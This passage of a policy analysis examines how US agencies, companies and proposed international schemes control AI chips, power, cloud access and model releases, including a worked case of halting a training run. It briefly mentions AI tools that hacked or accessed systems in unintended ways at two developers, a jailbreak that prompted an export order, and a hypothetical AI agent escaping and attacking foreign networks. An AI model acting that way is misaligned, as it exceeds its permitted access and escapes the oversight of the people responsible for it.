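Defenders of the government's approach can point to its speed. Amazon gave its warning on Thursday, and the models were offline by 10 p.m. on Friday. An ordinary regulation would have taken far longer. The chip rule for South-East Asia took sixteen months from reported draft to publication. If criminals or foreign spies had been about to use the jailbreak against banks or hospitals, even a week of consultation might have been too long.

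The government also had few other tools. The executive order's testing scheme was voluntary and did not yet exist, and CAISI could only advise. Commerce already had the is-informed letter, which it could use the same day and narrow just as easily when the facts became clearer. Handling OpenAI's case informally spared the company a formal order. When a Republican congressman asked about the agency's approach to rulemaking, Kessler defended this flexibility and said that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

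This is a good argument for letting someone act at once in an emergency, but a much weaker defence of how the government handled the following two and a half weeks. Lutnick could have sent the order on Friday and a written explanation on Monday without leaving the public exposed any longer. If Anthropic's source is right, officials also knew the launch date in advance and could have raised doubts about the safeguards before hundreds of millions of people had access.

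The restoration was slow even though the process was informal. Amazon's report concerned one technique, and Anthropic says that far weaker models could do the same work. With no published standard for lifting the order, the company spent 18 days negotiating with officials who disagreed about what they wanted.

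## How separate control points are joined

An AI project usually needs approval from several bodies, and governments and companies coordinate those decisions in various ways. Some arrangements have deadlines and a set procedure for resolving disagreements, while others depend on goodwill.

### The export-licence ladder

When a company asks the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence to export AI chips, the departments of State, Defense and Energy can also review the application. This procedure comes from *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), an executive order that President Clinton signed that December. The current rules are in BIS's *Part 750*.

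The three departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the supporting law and regulation. If a department misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the application goes to a committee, and a department that dislikes the result can appeal to a more senior committee. There are three committees in all, each chaired by a Commerce official.

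| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | 9 days | 9 |
| Review by departments | State, Defense and Energy make recommendations | 30 days | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair alone | 14 days | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote of assistant secretaries | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote of department heads | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
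| President | The president | 5 days to appeal, no limit to decide | 90, when the case arrives |

The periods add up to 90 days, the limit for deciding an application or sending it to the president. If nobody appeals within five days, the last decision is final.

Commerce has the most control at the Operating Committee, because the commerce secretary appoints the chair, who can overrule the other departments. On the next two committees, Commerce has one vote and can be outvoted. There were five voting members when Clinton signed the order, but one of them, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, became part of the State Department in 1999, which left four. The order has no rule for a two-to-two tie.

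Later appeals also need more senior support. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign any later ones. A Defense Department analyst worried about a chip sale may therefore have to convince the defense secretary that the sale is worth a dispute with another cabinet member.

The 90-day period can run much longer than 90 calendar days because the clock stops while an applicant answers questions, while officials check a foreign buyer through government channels, and while another government prepares a promise about how the buyer will use the goods. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs late, the applicant does not get a licence automatically, and the 1995 order gives the applicant no right to sue. BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)*, which describes the first committee, gives 14 days as an average.

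Licence applicants have some protection against an unexplained refusal. Before denying a licence, BIS must send the applicant a letter giving the legal basis, the reasons (as far as national security allows), any changes that might lead to approval, and the name of an official to talk to. The applicant has 20 days to reply and can appeal within BIS after a final denial. Anthropic received none of this in June 2026, because an is-informed letter imposes a licence requirement and these steps start only when someone applies for a licence.

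### The ladder in practice

The H200 sales to China tested the procedure. According to a Financial Times report in The Business Times, *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*, Commerce had finished its analysis by early February 2026, but the State Department wanted tougher conditions. Chinese customers were waiting to learn the terms before ordering. If the applications arrived when the new rule took effect on 15 January, State was still within its 30 days. According to Asia Financial's *Nvidia AI Chip Sales to China Delayed Again on Security Review*, Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, took the department's resistance as a sign of "real and significant risks".

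Later in the year, however, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, reportedly pushed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people for this in November, two of whom said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. Stanciuc (2026) relayed the account in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* but had not verified it independently.

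The Operating Committee's chair may overrule an objection, so overruling one does not in itself break the rules. BIS would have broken them if it issued the licences without sending the disputes to that committee, or before the other departments had had their five days to appeal. If those departments could have appealed but did not, they share responsibility for the sales.

The ladder also does not help a department that wants a new restriction. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, cited six unnamed sources who said President Trump had approved action against suspected chip smuggling in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick failed to carry it out each time. On 5 November the treasury secretary, the defense secretary, the secretary of state and the trade representative reportedly argued against Lutnick in the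 Oval Office. Trump told them to get it done, and Lutnick then offered to "develop some options and come back".

A Commerce spokesperson denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick at a meeting earlier that day and did not immediately comment on the rest. BIS released its rule on South-East Asia and remote access five days after the article appeared, though that may not be the action the president had approved. If the sources are right, four cabinet members and the president could not quickly get Commerce, the only department with the power to issue the restriction, to issue it. If the dispute had been over a chip company's application, the secretaries of state and defense would have needed only the energy secretary's vote to defeat Lutnick on the review board, and the vote would have come by a known date. The treasury secretary and the trade representative have no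 vote on that board.

BIS can also approve a foreign buyer in advance, so exporters don't need a licence for each shipment. A committee of the same departments has 30 days to decide on the buyer, and a department that disagrees can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, according to a copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile.

### Foreign-investment review

A foreign company can also gain influence over a control point by buying the business that holds it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews such purchases for national security risks. The treasury secretary chairs the committee, and its members include the departments of Commerce, Defense, State, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security. Treasury names at least one other department to co-lead each case.

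The committee has 45 days for a first review and another 45 if it needs to investigate, with a possible 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances. It can approve the purchase, negotiate conditions with the companies, or send the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide. Companies with a simple case can file a short declaration and usually get a response in 30 days.

CFIUS works by consensus, so a single department that sees an unresolved risk can keep the committee from clearing a deal. In December 2024 its members could not agree whether Nippon Steel should be allowed to buy US Steel, and they sent the case to President Biden, who blocked the purchase eleven days later. President Trump ordered a new review and allowed the deal in June 2025 with conditions, including a special share that gives the government a veto over some company decisions.

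When time is running short, companies often withdraw their filing and resubmit it, which restarts the review period. Many purchases don't require a filing, but the government can still undo an unfiled deal years later. In May 2024 Biden ordered MineOne, a cryptocurrency-mining company with Chinese owners, to sell land it had bought in 2022 within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. MineOne already had power and machines at the site. It had not told the committee about the purchase, and the committee learned of it through a tip from the public.

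### A lead agency and a common timetable

Under federal fast-track permitting, each agency still makes its own decision, but all of them work to one schedule. A 2015 law known as FAST-41 set up the process for large infrastructure projects. A lead agency draws up the timetable with the others, and a small office called the Permitting Council publishes it online, so anyone can see which agency is late.

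If agencies disagree about the timetable, the council's executive director mediates. A dispute still unresolved after 30 days goes to the White House budget office, which must settle it within 60 days of the original complaint. The office's decision on the schedule is final, but it can't order an agency to grant the permit. An agency that misses a date has to explain why and propose a new one, and the project still has to wait.

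In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, along with the power lines, generators and other equipment that supply them. The order lets the Permitting Council put qualifying projects on its public website, where they can get a published schedule without all the other benefits of the 2015 law. It also tells agencies to look for types of construction they can exempt from lengthy environmental review, and opens more federal land to data centres.

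Saving time is worth a lot to a developer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre about $178 million over its lifetime, and a one-year delay about $550 million. Doubling its electricity price would cost $441 million. They acknowledge that their model rests mostly on public data and many assumptions, but the estimates of other costs would have to be far off to change the ranking.

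There is much less reason to think federal fast-tracking saves that time. Most data centres stand on private land and need few federal permits, so they usually wait for a utility, a county or an air-quality agency. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had its first 147 megawatts running within 13 months, and its first NVIDIA chips arrived in June 2025, a month before Trump signed the order. Any comparison of fast-tracked projects with others would also have to account for well-prepared developers being more likely to apply.

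### Conditions that tie one permission to another

An agency can use a permission it controls to set terms on matters it doesn't otherwise regulate. Microsoft's partnership with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is an example. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The companies also signed an agreement on security and the responsible use of the technology, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments. G42 had promised to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

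Microsoft needed American export licences to send advanced chips to its own data centres in the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025 it said that the Biden administration had licensed the equivalent of 21,500 NVIDIA A100 chips and the Trump administration a further 60,400, after the company met strict cybersecurity and other conditions. The US government used its control over chips to influence who supplied G42's equipment, who sat on G42's board and how Microsoft secured its data centres.

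The Commerce Department decides whether a company has kept to a licence's terms. Under Part 750, BIS can revoke a licence without notice, and a licence is void from the start if the applicant made a false or misleading statement to get it. Losing a licence is a serious threat to a company waiting for its next shipment, but much less so to one that already has all the chips it wants.

A new government can also drop conditions set by the previous one. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres to developers who brought enough clean power for their sites and met security standards. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025, in the same document that sped up permits. Conditions are harder to drop once a company has accepted them in a signed lease or licence.

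### Sharing information about software flaws

Holders of control points can also share information and still make their own decisions. Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days, until 2 July 2026, to work with AI companies and operators of essential services to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury must consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA.

Under the White House order, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws so that, for example, two companies don't both run expensive models on the same hospital software while nobody checks the water company's. It also confirms that reported flaws are real, which matters because AI models can produce many plausible false reports. It then helps decide which flaws to fix first and distributes the repairs.

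The Treasury can set up this system but can't make anyone use it. The order doesn't require a developer to report a flaw its model has found or a software company to repair one, and it has no procedure for handling disagreements between them about which flaws are most urgent. It sets no deadlines beyond the 30 days for setting up the system, so a flaw can go unrepaired indefinitely even though everyone in the clearinghouse knows about it.

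The order also doesn't connect the repairs to the release of models. A developer could in principle delay a model that is good at finding flaws until the worst ones it has found are fixed, and the people running the clearinghouse would know how many flaws were still unfixed.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. No one from Amazon or Microsoft, the two largest cloud providers, is on the list.

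The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, internal teams to run them, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported. The companies will also work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Such incidents had already occurred at OpenAI and Anthropic.

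Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

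None of the four runs an agency that licenses chips or approves grid connections. Ferguson can bring cases against companies that deceive consumers, and Michael works for a department that buys AI and reviews export licences. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, but that doesn't let him block a model. Trump announced the Force without stating any authority for it, and El Cronista found nothing that gave it a role in enforcing the accord.

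The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do about AI, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The deadline would be 1 February 2027 if the 120 days are counted from the announcement. At its first meeting, in October, the Force adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, risks involving biology and dual-use technology, and how to control models and hold someone accountable for them.

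Kupor, the vice chair, wants the government to be able to check companies' safety claims. In an interview covered by MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that auditors could report to a company's board while officials kept the power to verify the findings and take enforcement action. That would be a substantial change from the accord, under which companies choose and pay their own auditors. It would probably need a new law, or at least an agency willing to apply an existing law in a new way.

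On 3 December officials met the signatories and agreed some dates, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper:

- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce controls on its models.
- By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum standards for those controls.
- By the same day, each company will "aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is keeping to the accord.

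The companies may hire their auditors a month before settling the standards those auditors will apply. That could work well if the auditors help write the standards, but an auditor that does so will later be judging its own work. The Force's recommendations may also be due a day after the board committees are due to meet, so the Force would have little time to learn from what the committees find. The White House named no penalty for missing a date.

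The government has taken a similar approach to electricity. In March 2026 seven technology companies signed a voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to cover the cost of the power plants and network equipment their data centres need. In July the administration extended it to utilities, state officials and data-centre developers. MeriTalk notes that the pledge imposes no binding federal requirements. If a company breaks it, a state commission has to decide who pays, as it would without the pledge.

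### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October 2026 and announced it on 5 November. Two senior officials chair it for the attorney general, and its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. According to National Law Review, it will organise criminal and civil cases involving AI, keep offices from interfering with each other's work, recommend priorities and write guidance on prosecutions. It is also the department's main contact with Clayton's Force.

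Under the memorandum, prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. The memorandum doesn't appear to require the task force's approval, though the law firm expects the extra step to slow investigations. Defence lawyers will also have another office to lobby. But the attorney general can settle disagreements between the department's offices, which Clayton can't do for Commerce and the Treasury.

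### Ownership and contracts

A company can join control points by buying them. NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, which hosts millions of open models and datasets, for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion goes to investors and up to about $1 billion is for keeping employees, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. The companies expect to close the deal in the first half of 2027. NVIDIA would then also own the main place where developers publish and download open models.

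The Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let NVIDIA capture a "fundamental distribution point for AI", two people told Reuters (*US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, republished by NDTV). Investigators have also looked at NVIDIA's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. NVIDIA supplies OpenAI and Anthropic, owns part of both, and may soon host the models of their open-weight competitors.

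Huang has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to other companies' chips and that nobody will need NVIDIA hardware to use it. One reason to believe the promise is that the site is valuable largely because everyone uses it. NVIDIA could still favour its own products in less obvious ways, for example by making new models run best on its chips from the first day. It would also learn before its competitors which models and tools are becoming popular.

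Unlike a project that needs a permit, a merger can go ahead if the government does nothing during a waiting period. The companies notify the government and wait, normally for 30 days, or until 30 days after they have answered a request for more information. To stop the deal, officials have to persuade a court that it would probably harm competition. The court won't consider whether NVIDIA ought to control the release of open models as a matter of national security, unless that also affects competition.

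Cloud companies have more often used contracts. In a January 2025 report, Federal Trade Commission staff examined the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received shares or rights to future revenue, and in some cases a say in the developer's decisions or exclusive rights. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services. This makes it hard for a developer to switch providers, even if it thinks its current one is too strict or too careless.

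Under an October 2025 agreement, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft, which held about 27 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit company. Some of Microsoft's rights lasted until OpenAI built artificial general intelligence, a system roughly as capable as people at most valuable work. An independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration by OpenAI that it had built such a system. Executive Order 14409 has no comparable procedure for settling disagreements about how powerful a model is.

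Governments can influence a private company's choices without owning any of it. Huang resigned from NVIDIA on 12 November 2026, after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, and the board reinstated him eleven days later. According to Business Standard's *After 11 days as interim CEO*, the board said it had heard from senior US officials and was confident that his return posed no risk to national security. No law required NVIDIA to ask the government who should run it, but it had good reason to ask because its sales depend on export licences.

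### Joining control points across borders

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a coalition of democracies that would build and govern AI infrastructure together. Members would fast-track one another's investments, cooperate on supplies such as critical minerals, jointly research AI safety and security, and adopt common standards for reporting incidents. The researchers estimate that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany, so faster permits would help some members more than others.

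Each government would keep the final say over its own decisions, and the proposal relies on shared interests to settle disputes. American and German officials may agree that the coalition should lead in AI but still compete for the same data centre. The proposal's stated aim is to change where data centres are built without speeding up construction overall. Faster permits in every member country would probably still speed it up, unless shortages of chips or equipment held it back.

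Others want an international agreement that could slow AI down. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a "pause button" that would stop anyone from training a model above a compute threshold. One of them works for PauseAI, which campaigns for such a pause. Under their scheme, chips would have built-in limits on how much they could compute or how many could work together. An international register would track chips from factory to user. Treaties and national laws would limit chip production and exports, and determine who could use large clusters.

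They compare these parts to the legs of a tripod, which falls over if one is missing. A limit on compute does little unless someone can detect a secret cluster and has the authority to close it. They also compare the sequence to taxation. A tax code sets what people owe, employers withhold some of it in advance, and auditors later recover what is missing. Similarly, an agreement would set the threshold, chip licences would prevent most violations, and inspectors would look for the rest.

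An expert panel would lower the threshold as algorithms improved. For example, if a model reached a known level of ability with a tenth of the compute its predecessor needed, the panel would have a reason to tighten the limit. This is a sensible way to keep the threshold current, but a country with a large AI industry might refuse to accept a lower one. The proposal also depends on hardware that doesn't yet exist in a secure form. The co-authors accept that the technology and the political will are both lacking, and present the scheme as a description of what a pause would take.

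After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a much smaller first step: a channel for the United States and China to communicate about AI incidents, and a regular dialogue on the technology. Each country can use the channel to warn the other, for instance that an AI agent has escaped and is attacking foreign networks. Neither has to answer questions by a deadline, allow inspections or stop a training run. But a quick, believable explanation could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

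### Stopping one training run

Suppose the US government learns that an American developer is training a model that seems exceptionally dangerous and wants to stop it. The developer rents 32,000 chips from an American cloud provider. The chips draw 48 of the 150 megawatts used by the building they are in, and other customers use the rest. The training run needs 90 days to reach 10²⁶ operations and is now on day 30.

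| Control | Speed | Precision | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Officials can block deliveries in a day, but the run needs no more chips | Low: affects all the company's future projects | Lost sales; delays for unrelated work |
| Power | Minutes once the utility acts | Low: affects the whole building | Other customers lose 102 megawatts of computing; a sudden drop in demand may disturb the grid |
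| Cloud | Minutes to hours | High for the customer, lower for the particular model | The developer's other services may stop |
| Release | Too late to affect training | High: applies to one model | Few at first; the developer can still use the model internally |

Chip controls can't stop this run, but they would matter if the developer planned to double the cluster on day 45. They could also keep the company from building a replacement afterwards.

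If the utility cuts the power, the site's diesel generators may keep the chips running until the fuel runs out. The utility would also have to justify disconnecting a customer that had paid its bills. When the power comes back, the developer can continue from its last saved copy of the model and may have lost only a few minutes of work.

The cloud provider is in the best position to stop a large training run. It can suspend the developer's account, or it can probably identify the machines involved, because a run on 32,000 chips produces a distinctive traffic pattern, and switch off only those, leaving the developer's other services running. Stopping a run is harder if the developer owns the data centre, because no outside provider can switch off the machines. The government then has to persuade the developer, get a court order or ask the utility to cut the power.

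Switching off the machines doesn't delete the saved copy of the model. After 30 days, training has used about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the EU threshold. If the developer moves the copy to another provider with 16,000 similar chips, it can finish training in 120 days. With 750 chips, that would take about seven years, so large providers matter much more than small ones, at least for this run.

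The government would therefore need the first provider to suspend the training job and keep its saved copy of the model from leaving, other large providers to refuse to resume the job, and the developer not to release or use the partly trained model. These steps have to happen at nearly the same time, because a model can be copied within hours. Chip controls can follow over the next few months. Cutting off the power is best kept for when the data center's operator refuses to cooperate.

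The legal steps are harder to coordinate than the technical ones. Commerce could probably forbid the developer to send the model abroad, using an is-informed letter as it did with Fable 5. No general American law lets an official stop a company from training a model in the United States, so stopping the training might depend on the provider's contract with the developer, a court order or voluntary cooperation. An American provider would find it difficult to refuse a request from the White House, but a developer that lost a large training run this way might well sue the provider.

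A mistaken suspension would be expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt data centre earns nearly $200 million a month, so leaving 48 megawatts idle for a week would cost roughly $22 million. That is a modest price for checking a serious warning, but a suspension lasting months would ruin a small developer.

If the same run were in Malaysia, on machines belonging to a Singaporean company, the American government could not order the suspension. It could threaten to withhold future chips, but the operator might not need a delivery in the 60 days the run has left. Malaysia could act at once by cutting the building's power or ordering the operator to stop. Washington would have to convince Malaysian officials that the danger was real, possibly by showing them intelligence it would rather keep secret.

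## Whether one body should have the final say

One reason to give one body the final say is that stopping a single training run could require action by a cloud provider, a utility, the Commerce Department and a judge. This could mean a separate office for each permission, with one deciding on chip exports, another on grid connections and another on model releases, or it could mean a single office for all of them.

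A country can make separate bodies responsible for different decisions without merging them. In the EU, the European Commission has the main powers over general-purpose models, while Ireland's regulator sets the rules for connecting data centres to the Irish grid. A merger would not guarantee clear responsibility, since a large AI department could keep an applicant waiting while its divisions argued.

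### The argument for a single owner

Supporters of giving one body the final say argue that when several bodies share a decision, applicants wait longer and officials can blame each other for mistakes. They add that one body could build expertise that scattered offices can't. They accept that it might abuse its power, but expect the gains to outweigh that risk.

Multiple vetoes can slow a project down, but the lack of a deadline seems to matter at least as much as the number of reviewers. China's planning commission, acting alone, left orders for H200 chips unanswered for about eight months, while four American departments can review an export licence on a fixed timetable.

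Congress has just passed a bill that sets deadlines to speed up environmental permits. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026), it limits how long agencies may take and gives opponents 150 days to sue. Applicants can go to court if they think a discriminatory policy is delaying them. The agencies keep their separate powers. The House passed the bill on 1 December and sent it to the president, so it is too early to know whether it will save time.

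Giving one body the final say would make it easier to assign blame, but only if the law also required that body to explain its decisions. One cabinet secretary signed the Fable 5 order, and it is still unclear whose judgement he relied on. Congress would have to question the new body, but responsibility for AI is split among its committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that one broad AI bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had created by merging 22 agencies, answered to 88 committees and subcommittees.

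The claim about expertise is stronger. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called it "unhealthy" for every new administration to start a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Skilled people are more likely to join an office they expect to survive the next election. But testing a model's hacking abilities, simulating a power network and tracing the owners of a shell company are different jobs, so a merged agency would have to hire three sets of specialists and probably put them in separate divisions.

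Testers also don't need the power to block a release to do their work well, as Britain's AI Security Institute shows. Having that power could even reduce the information they get. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can trigger a restriction, and advises the government not to base its review thresholds on what companies volunteer.

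The risk of abuse is the hardest part to judge. If one agency could refuse a company's chips, electricity and releases, a company that annoyed its officials would risk its whole business, and lobbyists would know exactly whom to target. When Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon and then with Commerce, neither department could cut off the power to its data centres. Supporters of a single agency can reply that courts and journalists find it easier to watch one powerful office than a dozen obscure ones. That is true if the office works in public, which CAISSI no longer does. According to ABC News, the head of its parent institute is also its acting director. The White House could easily steer an office in that position.

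How much power one body should have depends on the harm it would be preventing. Many people would let one official block a model's release for a few weeks if the model might help someone start an epidemic. It would be much harder to justify giving that official permanent control over ordinary releases, let alone over grid connections.

### What redundancy can catch

Defenders of divided control argue that several reviewers catch more errors than one, that no office should have power over a whole industry, and that the people who promote a technology should not also regulate it.

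Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that overlapping agencies can protect against errors, though reformers usually treat them as waste. He pointed out that engineers duplicate parts for this reason. If a car has two independent brake circuits and each fails one time in ten, both will fail together only one time in a hundred.

Government reviewers can work in the same way. Suppose four independent reviewers each catch a dangerous project 30 per cent of the time and wrongly refuse 10 per cent of harmless ones. If all four must approve, a dangerous project gets through only when every reviewer misses it:

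1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76, so they stop 76 per cent of dangerous projects

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, so they refuse 34 per cent of harmless ones

If the applicant needs only one approval, all four reviewers must catch the danger to stop it. The chance of that is 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent. Adding reviewers therefore makes the public much less safe under this rule, but safer if every reviewer must approve.

| Rule | Dangerous projects stopped | Harmless projects refused |
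|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 10% |
| Four reviewers, all must approve | 76% | 34% |
| Four reviewers, any two can refuse | 35% | 5% |
| Four reviewers, one approval is enough | Under 1% | 0.01% |

Letting any two of the four reviewers together block a project works better on both measures than relying on a single reviewer, but it still misses most of the dangerous projects.

The rarer dangerous projects are, the more harmless ones a unanimity rule refuses for each dangerous one it stops. Suppose ten out of 1,000 projects are dangerous, and a single reviewer stops three of them and refuses 99 harmless ones. Four reviewers who must all approve stop seven or eight and refuse about 340 harmless ones. They refuse about 52 more harmless projects for each extra dangerous one they stop. That is worthwhile if the danger is a pandemic, but not if it is a modest increase in spam.

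All of this assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If all four accept the conclusion of the same laboratory report, they will all miss whatever the laboratory missed. Together they will then catch 30 per cent, the same as one reviewer, and the other three will add only delay. If they rely on a common report half the time and work independently the other half, they will catch about 53 per cent.

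Several departments discussed Fable 5 in June 2026, but their main public evidence was one report from Amazon. Another department on the call added an opinion, but not necessarily a test. Reviewers would be more independent if each had its own access to the model and recorded its findings before seeing the others'.

Reviewers may also relax when they know that others will check, a point Scott Sagan (2004) made about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. In the example, if each of the four reviewers became so careless that it caught less than 8.5 per cent of dangerous projects, together they would do worse than one careful reviewer. A single well-funded body could also do better than all four. If pooling their staff raised its catch rate to 80 per cent while it still refused only 10 per cent of harmless projects, there would be little reason to keep four separate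 reviewers.

### Keeping any one office from running the industry

Dividing powers among federal departments protects companies less than it seems to, because the department heads all work for the same president. The officials who discussed Fable 5 came from several offices, but the White House could direct all of them. Courts, Congress and the states are more independent of the president.

The states' role is now in dispute. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its original text would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Industry groups prefer one national rulebook because following many is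 expensive. The CCIA, one of these groups, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would set a federal minimum and let stricter state laws stand. States could then act as extra reviewers when federal officials were too lenient. Someone would still have to decide which laws count as stricter, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises. If a state required fewer reports but faster ones, for example, a court might have to decide whether its law was stricter.

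### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 and in 1954 gave it the job of both encouraging civilian nuclear power and licensing reactors for safety. Critics came to think its promotion of nuclear power was weakening its safety work. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to another agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy.

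The Commerce Department has a similar conflict of interest. Transformer notes that the department's mission is to create conditions for economic growth, and that some members of Congress have therefore considered moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State departments. Energy has supercomputers and national security experience, but moving CAISI there would replace one conflict of interest with another, because the department inherited the promotional half of the old atomic commission and has been trying to get AI data centres connected to the grid faster.

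Congress gave the decision to license a reactor to one body and took away that body's promotional work. The precedent therefore doesn't support dividing authority in general, although it is sometimes used that way. The new commission has five members, of whom no more than three may belong to the same party, so the safeguard against one person's judgement is within the body that makes the decision.

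Separation can also make a regulator too cautious. The nuclear industry has long complained of slow and expensive licensing, although high construction costs and weak demand also limited reactor construction. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

### Sharing a field without merging it

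In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi doubt that merging agencies with overlapping or connected powers is usually the answer. Congress often divides a field because agencies have different skills and because no committee wants to give up its share. A merger may only move disagreements inside one agency, where outsiders can't see them.

They recommend better coordination through duties to consult, formal agreements, joint rules and direction from the White House. In 2010, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency and the highway safety agency issued joint standards for cars, because greenhouse gas emissions and fuel economy depend largely on the same engineering. Each agency kept its own legal authority, but carmakers could design for both sets of rules at once.

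A duty to consult is weak if the agency doing the consulting can ignore the advice. Federal hydropower law imposes a stronger duty: when wildlife agencies recommend conditions to protect fish, FERC must adopt them or publish its reasons for refusing. Executive Order 14409 directs the agencies designing its testing scheme to consult the Commerce Department but doesn't require them to answer the department's objections.

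White House coordination is faster, but it depends on the president wanting the agencies to do their jobs. Outsiders usually can't enforce an agreement between agencies in court. Freeman and Rossi's approach therefore works best when Congress writes the duty to respond into law.

### Who would review and who would enforce

The Atlantic Council article argues against appointing a single AI lead, because the agencies do different work. CAISI would conduct safety reviews, CISA would supply threat information, and BIS could restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI. The government could suspend public access to a model only after finding broad, continuing harm, and would have to send that finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

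Under these rules, Congress would have received a written explanation of the 12 June order by 14 June. The order would have expired on 12 July, but this time limit would have made no difference because Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. The written finding is the more important reform, because Anthropic would have learned from it what to fix.

The proposal is less clear about what happens if CAISI finds a serious danger and BIS does nothing. A rule like the one for hydropower would help by requiring BIS to either act on the finding or publish its reasons for declining. The proposal also needs testers whom the White House can't easily pressure.

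De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, focuses more on procedure than on which agency should decide. She asks what makes a model subject to review, how long the review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn. A review would have a maximum length, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. It would have to end in one of a few listed outcomes, such as approval, approval with conditions or a limited delay to gather evidence, and officials would give written reasons for the outcome.

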